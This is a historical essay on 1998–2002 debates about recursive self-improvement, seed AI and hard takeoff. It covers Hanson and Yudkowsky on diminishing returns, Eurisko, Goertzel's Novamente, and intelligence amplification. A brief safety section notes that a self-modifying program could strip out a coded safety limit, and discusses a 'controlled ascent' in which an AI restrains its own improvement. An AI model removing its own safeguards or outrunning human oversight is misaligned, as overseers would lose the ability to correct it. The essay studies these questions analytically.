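Diminishing returns act like a *k* below 1 in Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy. Suppose a mind's first change to itself adds 10 points of ability on some scale, and each later change adds 0.8 times as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on. Five changes add about 34 points and ten add about 45, but the total never passes 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50. With a ratio of 1.1, ten changes add about 159 points, twenty add about 573, and the total grows without limit.

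The 50-point series and Yudkowsky's both have finite sums. Yudkowsky's adds up time, so its finite total allows unlimited doublings by a certain date, whereas the 50-point series adds up ability, so its finite total limits how far ability can improve.

The dispute became more organised in 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, though Good, who was invited, was not among them. Vinge replied to each, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians list. Hanson's own comment, which he later quoted on the list, gave two examples of improvement that had not sped itself up. Average IQ scores had risen dramatically but steadily over a century as people learned better ways to think and teach. Computers had for decades made engineers "smarter", in effect, without speeding up Moore's law,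 because the engineers got better but "their design tasks got harder".

Late in 1998 Billy Brown, another list member, argued that an AI's success in raising its own IQ by 1% doesn't show how hard the next 1% will be. It "could be 10% harder, or 0.5% harder", or no harder at all, and the only way to find out is to try. Hanson, quoting him, replied that this was his own point, since people who expected an explosion assumed that the task "make myself 1% smarter" stays equally hard.

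Brown's two figures lead to very different futures. Suppose the AI works faster in proportion to its intelligence, which doubles after about 70 gains of 1%. If each gain is 10% harder than the last, the AI then takes nearly 400 times as long to make each gain as it did at the start. If each is 0.5% harder, it takes about 70% as long, and is still getting faster.

Brown nevertheless expected raising intelligence to speed up progress greatly. He wrote the rate of progress as R × P × I / (T × C), where R is the resources available to each researcher, P the number of researchers, I their average intelligence, T the current level of technology and C the effort it takes them to communicate. Hanson thought Brown must have meant to multiply by T, though dividing by it makes sense if advanced technology is harder to improve. On that reading the formula restates the problem, because doubling I doubles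 the rate of progress, but faster progress also raises T sooner, and Brown did not say by how much. Hanson suggested that Brown test the claims in a specific mathematical model, which other people eventually did.

### Feedback into the improver

In the exchange that Hanson quoted, Yudkowsky answered that neither case has the right kind of feedback. The rise in IQ scores improved brains but not the process that was improving them. Under Moore's law, chips and even the tools for designing them improved, but the designers' brains did not. When something of roughly constant ability works on a problem, he argued, its gains dwindle. A mind that improves its own intelligence is different because each increase lets it see improvements it could not have thought of before.

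The new list is a real answer to the claim that easy gains come first. Suppose a program sorts 10,000 names by a beginner's method that needs about 50 million comparisons. The beginner can remove some wasted steps but will soon have nothing left to try. Someone who knows merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, can do the job in about 120,000 comparisons. The beginner had never heard of merge sort, so it wasn't on the beginner's list, even as a difficult item. But the example also supports Hanson. No method that works by comparing names can reliably finish in fewer than about 118,000 comparisons, so after merge sort's gain of some 400 times, only a per cent or two is left to gain, unless somebody thinks of a way to sort without comparing names and so starts another list.

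So Yudkowsky was right that the old cases can't show what happens when the improver improves. Moore's law had only a partial loop, because human thought stayed fixed. The old cases can still show that tasks get harder, and presumably they would have got harder for a machine too. Whether a full loop speeds up depends on whether the gains grow faster than the difficulty, and the new-list argument includes no estimate of either.

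Hanson asked Yudkowsky where his estimates came from if past growth in intelligence was no guide. Yudkowsky replied on 8 September 1998, referring to his long design document for a seed AI: "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He argued that in nature A improves B, as evolution improves humans. Even if humans took control of their own genes, A would be improving B while B improved A. In a seed AI, C would improve C, which nobody had seen happen.

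Hanson drew three lessons from the past. People try the easy big improvements first. The whole economy improves, not one creature by itself. And big, easy improvements are rare, so most growth comes from accumulating many small ones. He therefore questioned why an isolated AI would find a long series of big ones.

Yudkowsky thought that the record showed breakthroughs and bottlenecks instead of slow accumulation, at least over periods longer than 50,000 years. He cited the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. A self-improving AI would be more uneven still, because either each gain pays for the next or it doesn't. This seems right about the shape of the curve, and a series with a ratio near 1 does behave very differently on the two sides of it. It is less help with Hanson's question. Long bottlenecks between rare breakthroughs are also what you would expect if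 big improvements are hard to find. (Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the dispute again in 2008.)

### What Eurisko was taken to show

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, came close to C improving C. It looked for new ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could also apply its heuristics to one another to produce new ones. Yudkowsky counted it among the few big successes in AI's "vast wasteland of useless failures", along with neural networks and the speech-understanding system Hearsay II. He wrote in 1998 that he would have given a 5% chance of a singularity when Lenat ran it.

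In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) attributed Eurisko's stall to its acknowledged weakness, which was that it could not program new domains (whole new subjects to think about) for itself. Eurisko could therefore improve the abilities it had but not add any. A program that understood its own architecture could design new abilities, and he guessed that reaching this point would be the last bottleneck before runaway improvement.

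The analysis uses three quantities. Power is the hardware, which stays fixed in the short run. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of that power. Intelligence lets the program rewrite itself to be more efficient, which makes it more intelligent, and so on. The program hits a bottleneck when extra intelligence produces almost no extra efficiency, and it reaches what Yudkowsky called the Transcend Point when each gain in intelligence produces enough efficiency for another gain at least as large.

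In the simplest version, intelligence is efficiency multiplied by power. The ratio of each gain to the one before is then the power multiplied by the efficiency that each point of intelligence adds. If each of a program's gains is 0.8 times the last, and it would stop at 50 points, then 25% more hardware raises the ratio to 1 and removes the ceiling without anyone changing the code. That fits Yudkowsky's remark that raw power might matter as much as all the complexities of architecture. It also means that a program stalling on a 1980s computer is weak evidence about how it would do on a more powerful one.

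Eurisko therefore gives both sides less support than they might want. Self-modification can evidently produce gains, and those gains can also stop. But a program that stops because it lacks one vital ability looks the same as one that stops because its returns are too low. To tell them apart, you would have to supply the missing ability and see whether the program starts improving again.

Yudkowsky wrote the analysis mainly to answer Max More, who thought human-level AI was certain to arrive eventually but doubted that drastic superintelligence would follow at once. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and strengthened it by noting that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might mark a bottleneck that stops every mind at about the same place. He replied that a much simpler process of growth, not human intelligence,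 wires human brains, so if anything hit a bottleneck, it was that process.

He also argued that an AI with every human ability would already be well past human level, since it could combine those abilities with a computer's speed and accuracy. He expected an AI to stall somewhere below human level, then jump quickly past it. If it did get stuck at human level, he thought it would stay there for ten years at most. But he repeated that More could be right.

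### Vinge's reply to the commentators

Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and once it existed, progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He had never meant that anything would become infinite. Hanson thought that a mind with human-level understanding could grasp a higher one at least in outline, and Vinge conceded that this had come to seem more and more plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but have extraordinarily good intuition because of the unconscious work beneath it.

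Vinge conceded less about speed, and offered little new argument for it. He repeated his comparison with natural selection and human foresight, though he said that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, restated the comparison as a claim that faster processors bring faster progress, and found two problems with it. Economic growth had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while brains ran no faster. Growth then hardly sped up during the twentieth century, even though computers became enormously faster. Hal Finney replied that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to make a difference, which would answer the second problem. Hanson said that even a true link between processor speed and progress would not support Vinge's estimate of a few years unless someone could say how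 strong the link was.

Vinge also argued against his own prediction. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity had obviously been impossible, using a law Vinge called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If so, each thousandfold improvement in hardware raises that maximum by the same amount. Engineers would keep trying to build larger systems, and the systems would keep failing. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

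He suggested a test based on how programming developed. If programmers went on specifying exactly what their systems do, he would bet on Murphy. If the most powerful systems came to rely on unpredictable, biological methods, so that in ten or fifteen years people could best describe them in animal terms, he thought the singularity was likely. Neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, took over much of AI in the 2010s, so on this test the evidence has gone against Murphy.

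In his September message to the list, Vinge ranked the outcomes by how likely he thought they were. His first choice was a very hard takeoff, starting in a network of many small processors. His second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification, which he had called the much easier road in 1993, tied for third with a gentle change in which society as a whole becomes the superhuman mind.

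### Fabulich's two cases

Vinge's logarithm implies that equal steps in ability need exponentially growing resources. In October 2000 another member of the Extropians list argued that a smarter brain must be better at seeing how to improve itself. Fabulich (2000), in *Intelligence increase*, agreed, but considered the case where each equal step in intelligence requires solving a problem that takes exponentially more computation. In that case, the mind solves each problem faster than its earlier self could have, but the computation needed grows faster than the mind's ability, so progress keeps slowing.

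Suppose that a mind at level *n* works *n* times as fast as it did at level 1, and that moving up from level *n* takes 2ⁿ days of work at the original speed. The first five steps take 2, 2, 2.7, 4 and 6.4 days. The tenth takes over three months and the twentieth more than 140 years. The mind at level 20 is twenty times as fast as it was at level 1, so it has become better at improving itself at every step, as Yudkowsky required.

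Fabulich also gave the opposite case, which he called the singularity picture, where intelligence grows exponentially while the work for each step grows only linearly. If every step doubles the mind's speed and the *n*th step takes *n* days of work at the original speed, the first five steps take 1, 1, ¾, ½ and 5⁄16 of a day, and later steps keep getting shorter. However many steps there are, they take no more than four days in total.

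He did not choose between the two, and wrote that "we're basically in the dark here". Nobody knew how much computation it takes to make a mind smarter. The only minds available to experiment on were human brains, and even someone who knew what to change in a brain would have had no tools precise enough to do it.

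## 2000 to 2002: designs for a program that improves itself

A program would be much easier to experiment on than a human brain. Its programmers can read and edit every line, and in principle the program can too. Yudkowsky had announced a half-finished design for such a program in September 1998, under several titles, one of them "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". (In Vinge's fiction, a Power is a superintelligence.)

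In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) initially argued that building a mind would take an industry, because it was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He wanted volunteers to write the core as open-source software and companies to build on it, starting with an intelligent debugger for programmers. The seed AI would follow by 2010, or preferably by 2005. These dates were targets for finishing before nanotechnological weapons arrived, not forecasts. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note that a private team might do all the work in three stages. He attributed this change to a better understanding of the design and cited no results from a running program. The design document grew into *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, and in 2002 he wrote a more formal account for a book that Goertzel was co-editing.

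### What the program has to understand

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Most of the chapter is about the general intelligence that a program would need before it could do any of this. He warned against relying on an unintelligent program to become intelligent by rewriting itself. In a February 2002 email, he guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into making the program improve itself and 10% into making it "Friendly", his word for safe and benevolent.

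He expected a designed mind to be easier to improve than an evolved one because natural selection can't make coordinated changes. The genetic code has 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so there is room for new amino acids. But giving a spare word a new meaning would wreck nearly everything built from genes that already use it, unless millions of other changes happened at once. Programmers routinely make coordinated changes by redefining a command and editing every line that calls it, and a seed AI would do the same to its own code.

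How much it could do would depend on how well it understood its own code. Yudkowsky set out four levels:

1. It can rewrite code without changing the method the code uses. Optimising compilers, which turn a programmer's text into faster machine instructions, already did this without understanding anything.
2. It knows roughly what a piece of code is for. Programmers often keep items in a "stack", where the last item in is the first one out, and there are two common ways to build one. A program at this level would see what the two have in common. Yudkowsky thought that working this out unaided was already beyond the AI of 2002.
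3. It can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, with the particular method responsible. It could then invent other methods and test them.
4. It has a concept of intelligence as something the whole system produces, and can trace a line from that concept through its own thinking down to the source code.

He added that a program able to invent a method would not necessarily invent a better one than its programmers would. The list describes a program's understanding, but runaway improvement depends on the results it produces, so a program could reach the fourth level and still contribute little.

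### Advantages over brains

Yudkowsky granted that the human brain had far more raw computing power than any machine of the day, that evolution had probably put more work into the brain's lower levels than a programming team could, and that humans are "proven software". But he also listed advantages that a mind on a computer might have over people.

Speed is the most obvious advantage a computer has over a brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip of 2002 could execute billions of steps in sequence in that time. At two billion steps a second, the chip is ten million times as fast. But the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections working at once, and the chip would have to process them one at a time. If all of them signalled at the full rate, the chip would need about four months to process one second of brain activity. Yudkowsky therefore claimed a speed advantage mainly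 for simple, routine thinking, and said only that it was possible for thought in general.

A computer mind could also add hardware. By his figures, the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning, grew about sixfold in the human line over five million years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might also get the money for hundreds of times as much computing at once, and all of it could go into one mind. People solve hard problems in groups because nobody can build one big human, but he thought one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

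The most original idea was to give the program a sense for code. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who lacks even a visual cortex and has to draw one pixel at a time. A program with the right "codic" sense might recognise a fault in code as people recognise a face, at a glance. It could then beat people at programming, the skill that self-improvement needs most, while its general intelligence was still well below theirs.

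He also counted immunity to boredom as an advantage, because it would let a program give every part of its design the attention that people save for the interesting parts. *Singularity and the codic cortex*, a Foresight Institute blog post, disputes this, arguing that insects and present-day programs don't get bored but almost any intelligent mind probably would. The objection seems fair, since nothing would stop a system that never lost interest from polishing one routine forever.

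### From the programmers' work to the program's own

At the start, people would do nearly everything. The young AI would work on small parts of itself, using clear measures of success that the programmers supplied. If it maintained 3 of its 100 components, it could improve those 3 again whenever the programmers made it a little smarter, but this would have little effect on the whole system. As it took over more components, each upgrade would lead it to make more improvements of its own.

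The kinds of improvement the AI could find would also change. A program with a fixed set of tricks applies them all and stops. One that searches can go further with more computing power, but Yudkowsky noted that the power needed grows exponentially while the gains grow linearly. If each extra step of searching ahead takes ten times as much computing power, a computer a thousand times as powerful can search three steps further. Later, the AI would always be able to find plenty of minor improvements, but only the programmers could make it smart enough to find new kinds. Finally, its own changes would sometimes make it smart enough to do so, which is the new-list effect he had described to Hanson in 1998.

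In the last of Yudkowsky's stages, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers still make more of them. He wrote that the obvious next stages, in which the AI matches and then overtakes the programmers, were taboo in the field. Open-ended improvement comes after those stages. The AI can then continue without human help because each set of improvements reveals enough new ones to reach the next set. He admitted that "we have no idea" where open-ended improvement would begin or how fast progress would be after that.

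He argued that AI would not stay near human level for long. Humans are the first species clever enough to wonder about intelligence, so we would find ourselves at this level whether or not it marked a limit, and it would be a great coincidence if every way of increasing intelligence stopped working there. This is a good argument against a permanent limit at human level. That level still matters, though, because his own stages compare the AI with human programmers, and the AI stops needing their help once it surpasses them.

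*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), posted to SL4 the previous summer, was more concrete. The AI's parts would first have to work separately, then produce one "choreographed" thought together. The programmers would choose this thought in advance and keep debugging until it happened. Next, they would write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, put the AI in a simple model world where the concept is useful, and see whether the AI formed it again. After that, the AI would have to form "three", and eventually "number". Yudkowsky guessed that it could learn tic-tac-toe at some point during these steps.

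The post divides the program's development into three stages. In the first, while the program is still working toward general intelligence, it modifies itself only through blind rules that improve other rules, as Eurisko did. In the second, it starts applying its intelligence to its own design, and replaces its programmers' code with its own machine code. The programmers' code is written in Flare, a language planned for the project. In the third, people mostly teach the program, raising its design skill to human level or giving it more hardware, until it reaches the singularity.

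Yudkowsky said here that a hard takeoff has begun when the AI is improving without much further human help and will not stop until it is well past human intelligence. This definition sets no time limit, so a ten-year climb would count, although it would not under the definitions based on duration. He thought a hard takeoff would most likely begin after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it equalled a human. For safety planning, he assumed that it could happen in the second stage or even the first.

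That assumption set the order of work. The framework for Friendly goals had to be in place before the AI moved to its own machine code or showed real creativity in modelling itself. Friendliness had to be finished before a hard takeoff, or the programmers needed at least a "controlled ascent", in which the AI would hold back its own improvement while people caught up on safety. Yudkowsky wanted this as one of the AI's goals and, where applicable, as a feature of the program. A feature alone would be weak protection, because a program that rewrites its own code can remove it. A goal works only if the AI really has it and can tell when it is improving too fast.

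He tied the safety deadlines to visible events because he could not say when a takeoff would begin. He believed he knew how to build many things that would be sufficient for a takeoff, but he had no idea which were necessary, so a program might take off with half of them missing.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

In November 1999 a member of the Extropians list had compared seed AI to the evolution of life, and Yudkowsky disputed the analogy. He explained his reason in full in the 2002 chapter, which divides any self-improving process into an improver and the material it works on. In *weak* self-improvement, the improver stays about the same while the material builds on itself. In *strong* self-improvement, better material makes the improver more intelligent.

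His two examples of the weak kind are human evolution and human culture. Over the past few million years, each adaptation for intelligence or language opened up new possibilities and often increased the selection pressure for more, so change in the human line accelerated, but natural selection itself remained blind. Culture then developed rapidly because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains doing the learning stayed essentially the same. A seed AI would differ from both because it would use what it learned about programming to improve itself.

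Both weak processes grew roughly exponentially, but Yudkowsky warned against inferring that a strong one would grow at least exponentially early on, or at most exponentially later. For example, suppose culture grows by a steady 10% a year, and an AI's yearly growth is 0.1% for each point of ability it has. At 10 points, the AI grows by 1% a year, more slowly than culture. At 100 points, the two grow equally fast, and at 1,000 points, the AI's ability doubles in a year. Someone who extrapolated from culture would expect too much of the AI at first and too little later. The warning doesn't show that the AI would reach 1,000 points, or that its growth would keep rising with its ability.

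Culture is a less clear example than evolution. Writing, algebra and controlled experiments all improved people's ability to find things out, but they did not change the brain, so culture was not strong self-improvement if the improver is the brain alone. If the improver also includes the brain's methods, as in Engelbart's picture of a person plus tools and training, then culture was partly a case of strong self-improvement, and it ran for thousands of years without a takeoff. The disagreement is over how much of the ability to improve lies in methods and how much in the underlying machinery. Yudkowsky thought the machinery mattered most, but his definition assumes this without supporting it.

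### Three depths of self-modification

The same question came up on SL4 on 27 February 2002. In a thread about milestones for seed AI, Goertzel distinguished three depths at which a mind might change itself, using the brain as his example:

- An ordinary brain keeps its low-level learning machinery but acquires new knowledge and new high-level ways of learning.
- An "uber-brain" could also add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals.
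- A brain that could rebuild itself molecule by molecule might replace its neurons with something else entirely.

Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel's ordinary brain matched his own weak self-improvement and that the other two matched his strong kind. This seems too simple, because the ordinary brain learns better ways of learning. The part that does the improving therefore changes, though only at the top level.

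Christian Szegedy, writing from the University of Bonn, doubted that the three depths were different in principle. Nearly every reasonably complex system is a universal computer, which means that it can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A mind confined to high-level changes could therefore simulate a mind that had rebuilt itself from the molecules up. It would just be slower. So the only difference left is efficiency, and Szegedy spelled out what it would take to show one: choose particular tasks, agree on a measure, and prove that one kind of system must do worse. The last part requires a lower bound, a proof that no method of a certain kind can be faster. He thought this almost impossible for most systems and tasks, and was sure that complexity theorists would have been talking about it if anyone had managed it. (Sorting by comparison, which can't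 go below a known number of steps, is a rare exception.)

Goertzel had told the list that he could put the distinctions into mathematics, "maybe next month". In March he posted *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel, 2002), in which he gave informal definitions and acknowledged that he had proved nothing with them. He now spoke of three kinds of self-modification. In *noetic* self-modification, changes in a system's state make it more intelligent. In *dynamical* self-modification, changes in its ways of thinking make it more intelligent. *Substructural* self-modification alters its basic components, and his example was a chip in the brain that multiplies 1,757,775,555 by 466,464,444 in a tenth of a second. He admitted that he could not see how this differed in kind from learning a new skill, and thought the difference was "mainly one of extent".

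That concedes most of Szegedy's point, but extent can matter a great deal. If the multiplication takes ten minutes with pencil and paper, the chip is 6,000 times as fast. Universality also assumes that the machine has as much memory as the simulation needs. Goertzel argued that any finite system must hit a ceiling unless it can change its components, which is compatible with everything Szegedy said. Engineers can choose between two designs without a lower bound by timing both on the same tasks. This is weaker than a proof, but it was possible in 2002.

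### Whether people could write the seed at all

Eugene Leitl had a more practical objection. Everyone has a limit to how complex a system they can build, and he thought that a team's limit is not much higher than an individual's and can even be lower. Because general intelligence is not simple, he predicted that people who coded an AI explicitly would fall short. He asked why they should do better than Lenat, whose later project of writing down common-sense knowledge had not impressed him. Leitl preferred noisy or evolutionary methods, in which nobody has to understand the result. In May 2000 he had pointed to evolved electronic circuits that did small tasks more compactly than human designs, while admitting that the method did not yet scale to complex tasks.

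Samantha Atkins, another member, answered that good designers divide a system into parts. If each part and the connections between parts are simple enough to understand, the whole can be more complex than anything people could build in one piece. A hundred components that may all affect one another have 4,950 possible pairings. Grouping them into ten modules of ten that interact only as modules reduces the number to 495.

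This works if a mind can be divided that way, and the people designing minds did not think it could. Yudkowsky described intelligence as many interdependent subsystems, and Goertzel had written that each part of such a program gets its meaning largely from its interaction with the others. Atkins accepted that a lot depends on who makes the divisions. That makes her reply hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on the person who made them.

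She also replied, "So we do a seed", meaning that people need to write only the beginning. But the seed would have to be good at improving software on purpose, and Atkins admitted that even human experts had little beyond rules of thumb for it. She thought most software could still become ten times better without much special knowledge. People leave it alone because they are afraid of breaking it and can't easily prove that they haven't.

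Leitl's prediction has held up better than the reply to it. When neural networks became the main approach in much of AI in the 2010s, people wrote the training procedure, and noisy training produced the complicated part that nobody could have written by hand. But the networks did not come from simulated evolution, the method Leitl had praised in 2000.

### Webmind, Novamente and the planned test

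Goertzel was the only person in the thread who had already built part of a large program. *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) describes the work of Webmind Inc., which had up to 50 scientists and engineers on the project across four continents. The company ran out of money in late March 2001, when investors abandoned technology start-ups. The first version of the program was meant to hold conversations in simple English, predict markets from data and news, and adjust its own settings after studying its performance. Goertzel expected to finish it in 18 to 24 months if he got new funding. He expected the program to be able to rewrite its own source code a couple of years after that, which might make its intelligence grow exponentially.

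Novamente was the successor to Webmind, and its first experiments in self-modification were to be more modest. The program would not rewrite its source code, which was in C++, a fast language in which it is easy to make mistakes. It would instead rewrite its "schemas", procedures that control its thinking, written in the team's own simpler language, Sasha. Goertzel expected schemas to run about a hundred times slower than equivalent C++ in the first version, and hoped to reduce this to ten times in the second. Using the simpler language would keep the system's complexity manageable.

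Leitl thought this was backwards, because a program improving itself needs more computing power than usual and has none to waste. With computing power doubling every 18 months, a hundredfold slowdown sets a project back ten years, and a tenfold slowdown sets it back five. Atkins sided with Goertzel. She argued that finding a better method and making it run fast are separate jobs, and that a machine can do most of the second one afterwards. She was probably right for a first experiment, where the aim is to find out whether the program can improve a procedure at all.

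Much of this could have been tested in 2002, if the schema module worked. Goertzel's team could have run two copies of Novamente on the same hardware, allowed only one to rewrite its schemas, and compared them on tasks that neither had practised. To test whether the improvement was strong in Yudkowsky's sense, they could then have given the original program and the improved program the same unimproved schemas to work on. Using the same schemas matters because later gains might shrink just because the easy ones had gone, as Hanson had argued. If the improved program found more improvements, it had become better at improving schemas. This could happen only if the procedures that rewrite schemas were themselves schemas, because otherwise the program could not rewrite them.

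Yudkowsky's billiard-ball milestones could be tested in the same way once someone had built the parts. Szegedy's question about efficiency could be answered by measuring running time on an agreed set of tasks, if no proof was required. Nobody could locate the point where improvement would become open-ended, because the only way to find it was to build a system that came close to it.

Leitl called Goertzel's test "a genuinely interesting experiment" and asked to hear how it went. There seems to be no published result. In June 2002, when someone asked how an AI would pick up abstract patterns of thought from people, Goertzel answered that schema learning would handle this in Novamente. At the time of a later talk, the team was teaching Novamente to play fetch in a simulated world, and Goertzel said that experiments with self-modification would become possible if the research succeeded. In 2006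 he said that reaching a positive singularity would take ten years, but only if people really tried. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he told a conference in 2009 that seven of those years remained.

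## 1999 to 2002: whether a machine could make weaker minds smarter

The people who argued about self-improving programs also argued about whether a machine could make people smarter. In March 2002 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that the singularity was intelligence amplification and AI "by definition", since either would improve on human intelligence. Many on the list hoped to benefit personally. In *FAQ*, a 1998 set of answers about transhumanism, Bostrom wrote that transhumanists tend to want to become superintelligences themselves, by gradually adding to their brains or by uploading. A wearable computer was the least drastic way to start.

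### Schoolchildren and the Putnam

In Vinge's story "Fast Times at Fairmont High", set around the 2020s, people wear computers in their clothes and contact lenses that draw pictures over what they see. *Vinge's Fast Times* (Finney, 2002), posted to the Extropians list on 25 April, describes the story. Its junior high pupils easily solve problems from the Putnam, a mathematics contest that is hard even for good university students. In a couple of hours they learn a programming language that took one boy's father three years, and they are afraid of the fifth graders, who are better still. Finney found the displays completely believable but not the children, because he couldn't see how better pictures and connections would make them so competent. One pupil takes biological boosters, but the school expects the same skills from those who don't.

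Yudkowsky answered about an hour later that this sounded reasonable. He expected that by the late 2020s wearable computers would work almost like an extra sense, and that children who had used them while their brains were most adaptable would use them better than adults. That may explain why fifth graders would beat their parents on the same equipment, but it doesn't explain the Putnam. People who learn a second language as small children usually speak it better than people who start at forty, but learning it early doesn't give them more ideas to express.

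Leitl objected that nearly all the information in such a system flows from the computer to the person, through the eyes and ears, and that eye tracking, gestures and speech carry very little back. He granted that wearers could do things no unaided human can, such as seeing with extra sensors or recording everything that happens to them, but he thought they would do little better on a standard IQ test unless they cheated by using a "remembrance agent".

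Sandberg was already using such a program at work, as he describes in *Amplifying Cognition*, a talk for an Extropy Institute conference. It compared the words he had just typed with a database of his mail, web pages and references, and listed related documents in a corner of the editor. He thought it aided his memory and, to a limited extent, amplified his thinking. He also asked why anyone would choose dangerous brain surgery and long training over a good wearable computer.

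Finney (2002) agreed with Leitl and proposed a test of whether the 2000 Putnam exam had even one question that a substantial fraction of a junior high class could answer with augmented reality, internet access and good mathematical software, even if the pupils had used these tools since they were babies.

One question on that exam asks for a proof that there are infinitely many whole numbers *n* for which *n*, *n* + 1 and *n* + 2 are each the sum of two squares. Software could quickly list examples, such as 8, 9 and 10 (4 + 4, 9 + 0 and 9 + 1) and the runs that start at 16, 72 and 80, but the pupil still has to show that the list never ends. She might notice that 4*k*⁴ + 4*k*² starts such a run for every whole number *k*, because it equals (2*k*²)² + (2*k*)², the next number is (2*k*² + 1)² + 0², and the one after that is (2*k*² + 1)² + 1². The software can check the formula once she has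 it, but finding it is the hard part, and Finney doubted that the tools in the story would help enough with that.

His test has a loophole, since he had linked to a page that gave the answers and a class with internet access could copy them. In the story many of the children do cheat. Finney had the impression that the school looked the other way, because getting help from the net was a skill they would use all their lives. A fresh exam closes the loophole only if nobody outside the class can supply the answers either. (By 2026 AI models could, so the class could pass with its tools in hand.)

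Atkins (2002) denied that this would be cheating. In her view, an IQ test should measure people with whatever means are "always with you". She asked how a computer you always have with you differs from the facts and techniques you keep in your head. She said that with the web and suitable software, she could already score arbitrarily higher on any IQ test.

Atkins and Leitl mostly agree that the pupil's exam score would rise with the tools and fall back without them, but Atkins judges intelligence by the aided performance and Leitl by the unaided ability. *Intelligence, IE, and SI*, a 1999 post to the Extropians list, supports Atkins's side because it defines intelligence by which problems an entity can solve and how well. That definition is sensible for an employer who just needs the problem solved.

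But a tool that is always with you can still do all the work. Suppose a pupil can phone a mathematician at any hour. Together they might solve nine of the Putnam's twelve questions, but if the mathematician would have solved the same nine alone, the pupil has contributed nothing. To find out whether a tool amplifies her intelligence, you need a third score, for the tool without her.

Finney and Yudkowsky disagreed on a different point, how well the class could perform with its tools. Finney expected it to fail even if it kept them.

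### Algernon's Law

Changing the brain would raise unaided ability, and Yudkowsky had written a guide to doing it, *Algernon's Law* (1996, updated 1999). The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. The law reads, "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage."

The argument is that human brains grew very quickly and recently, and that the big, easy mutations have probably all occurred by now. Any that made people much cleverer without doing harm would have spread. So a simple change that would make people much cleverer, but that they don't already have, probably does some harm elsewhere, at least by reducing the number of their descendants. The same should hold for a drug or an operation with the same effect as such a mutation. Yudkowsky compared the law to Murphy's law in engineering, which people should know by heart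 before starting a project. He wrote that it could be outwitted, but not by accident.

One way to improve on evolution is to find a change whose drawback no longer matters. Sandberg pointed out that a faster brain would have needed more energy when food was scarce. The brain uses about 20 watts, so a change that raised this by a quarter would require about 100 more kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in a banana. That might have killed someone in a hungry winter, but few people with a supermarket nearby would notice it.

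Another way is to pursue a goal that evolution didn't select for. Winning an argument helps a person's standing whether or not the argument is correct, so Yudkowsky suspected that the brain has special machinery for explaining away flaws. He thought that being able to turn it off, or even just see when it was running, would add as much to intelligence as everything else in his guide combined.

The law also covers only simple changes. Suppose two mutations are each harmful alone but very useful together, and each occurs in one birth in a million. Both will occur together in about one birth in a trillion, while natural selection removes each separately. A designer could add both at once. Designers also have computers and more storage space for a design than the genome provides. *overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, accounts for these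 exceptions by applying the law only to changes that evolution could have made but didn't.

Yudkowsky's main proposal was to accept the drawbacks of enhancement. He guessed that particular emotions evolved to call up particular abilities, so that frustration, for example, makes people try new combinations. Surgeons would find the spot in the brain that produces the right emotion and stimulate it continuously, preferably from childhood. The matching ability would be in constant use and would take neurons from neighbouring abilities. He called the resulting person a Specialist.

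A Specialist might lose more than he gained and still be useful to everyone else. If a problem needs level 8 in one ability, ten people at level 5 in everything may never solve it, while someone with an 8 in that ability and 2s in the rest might. (This assumes that ten 5s don't add up to an 8, which is true of some problems and false of many.)

Very little evidence supported any of this. The link between emotions and abilities was a hypothesis, and the guide called for a year of tests on chimpanzees before anyone operated on children. It also required the children's own informed consent, not just their parents'. Yudkowsky's best example of a human Specialist was himself. He had first relied on his rank in a school test, then realised that the statistics were "totally worthless" because he had skipped a grade.

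Drugs gave slightly better evidence that enhancement has drawbacks. Sandberg reported that caffeine improves attention but makes people worse at dealing with contradictory or uncertain signals, and that memory drugs typically help up to some dose and do harm above it. These findings fit the law, but most drugs have side effects whatever they are for.

Even if changing the brain worked, it would be slow. In November 2001 Mark Walker, another subscriber, wanted people to pursue genetic engineering for intelligence as enthusiastically as they had once pursued the moon landing. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Intelligence enhancement*, replied that being able to alter DNA at will brings us no closer to a smarter mind than being able to type any ones and zeros. He added that each attempt would take 14 years to test and would be illegal. Even if someone had started at once, only one test would have finished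 before 2020, the date he had given for smarter-than-human AI. A reply in the thread suggested enlarging a pygmy chimpanzee's neocortex by half to see whether it became more intelligent, which would take perhaps three to five years per attempt.

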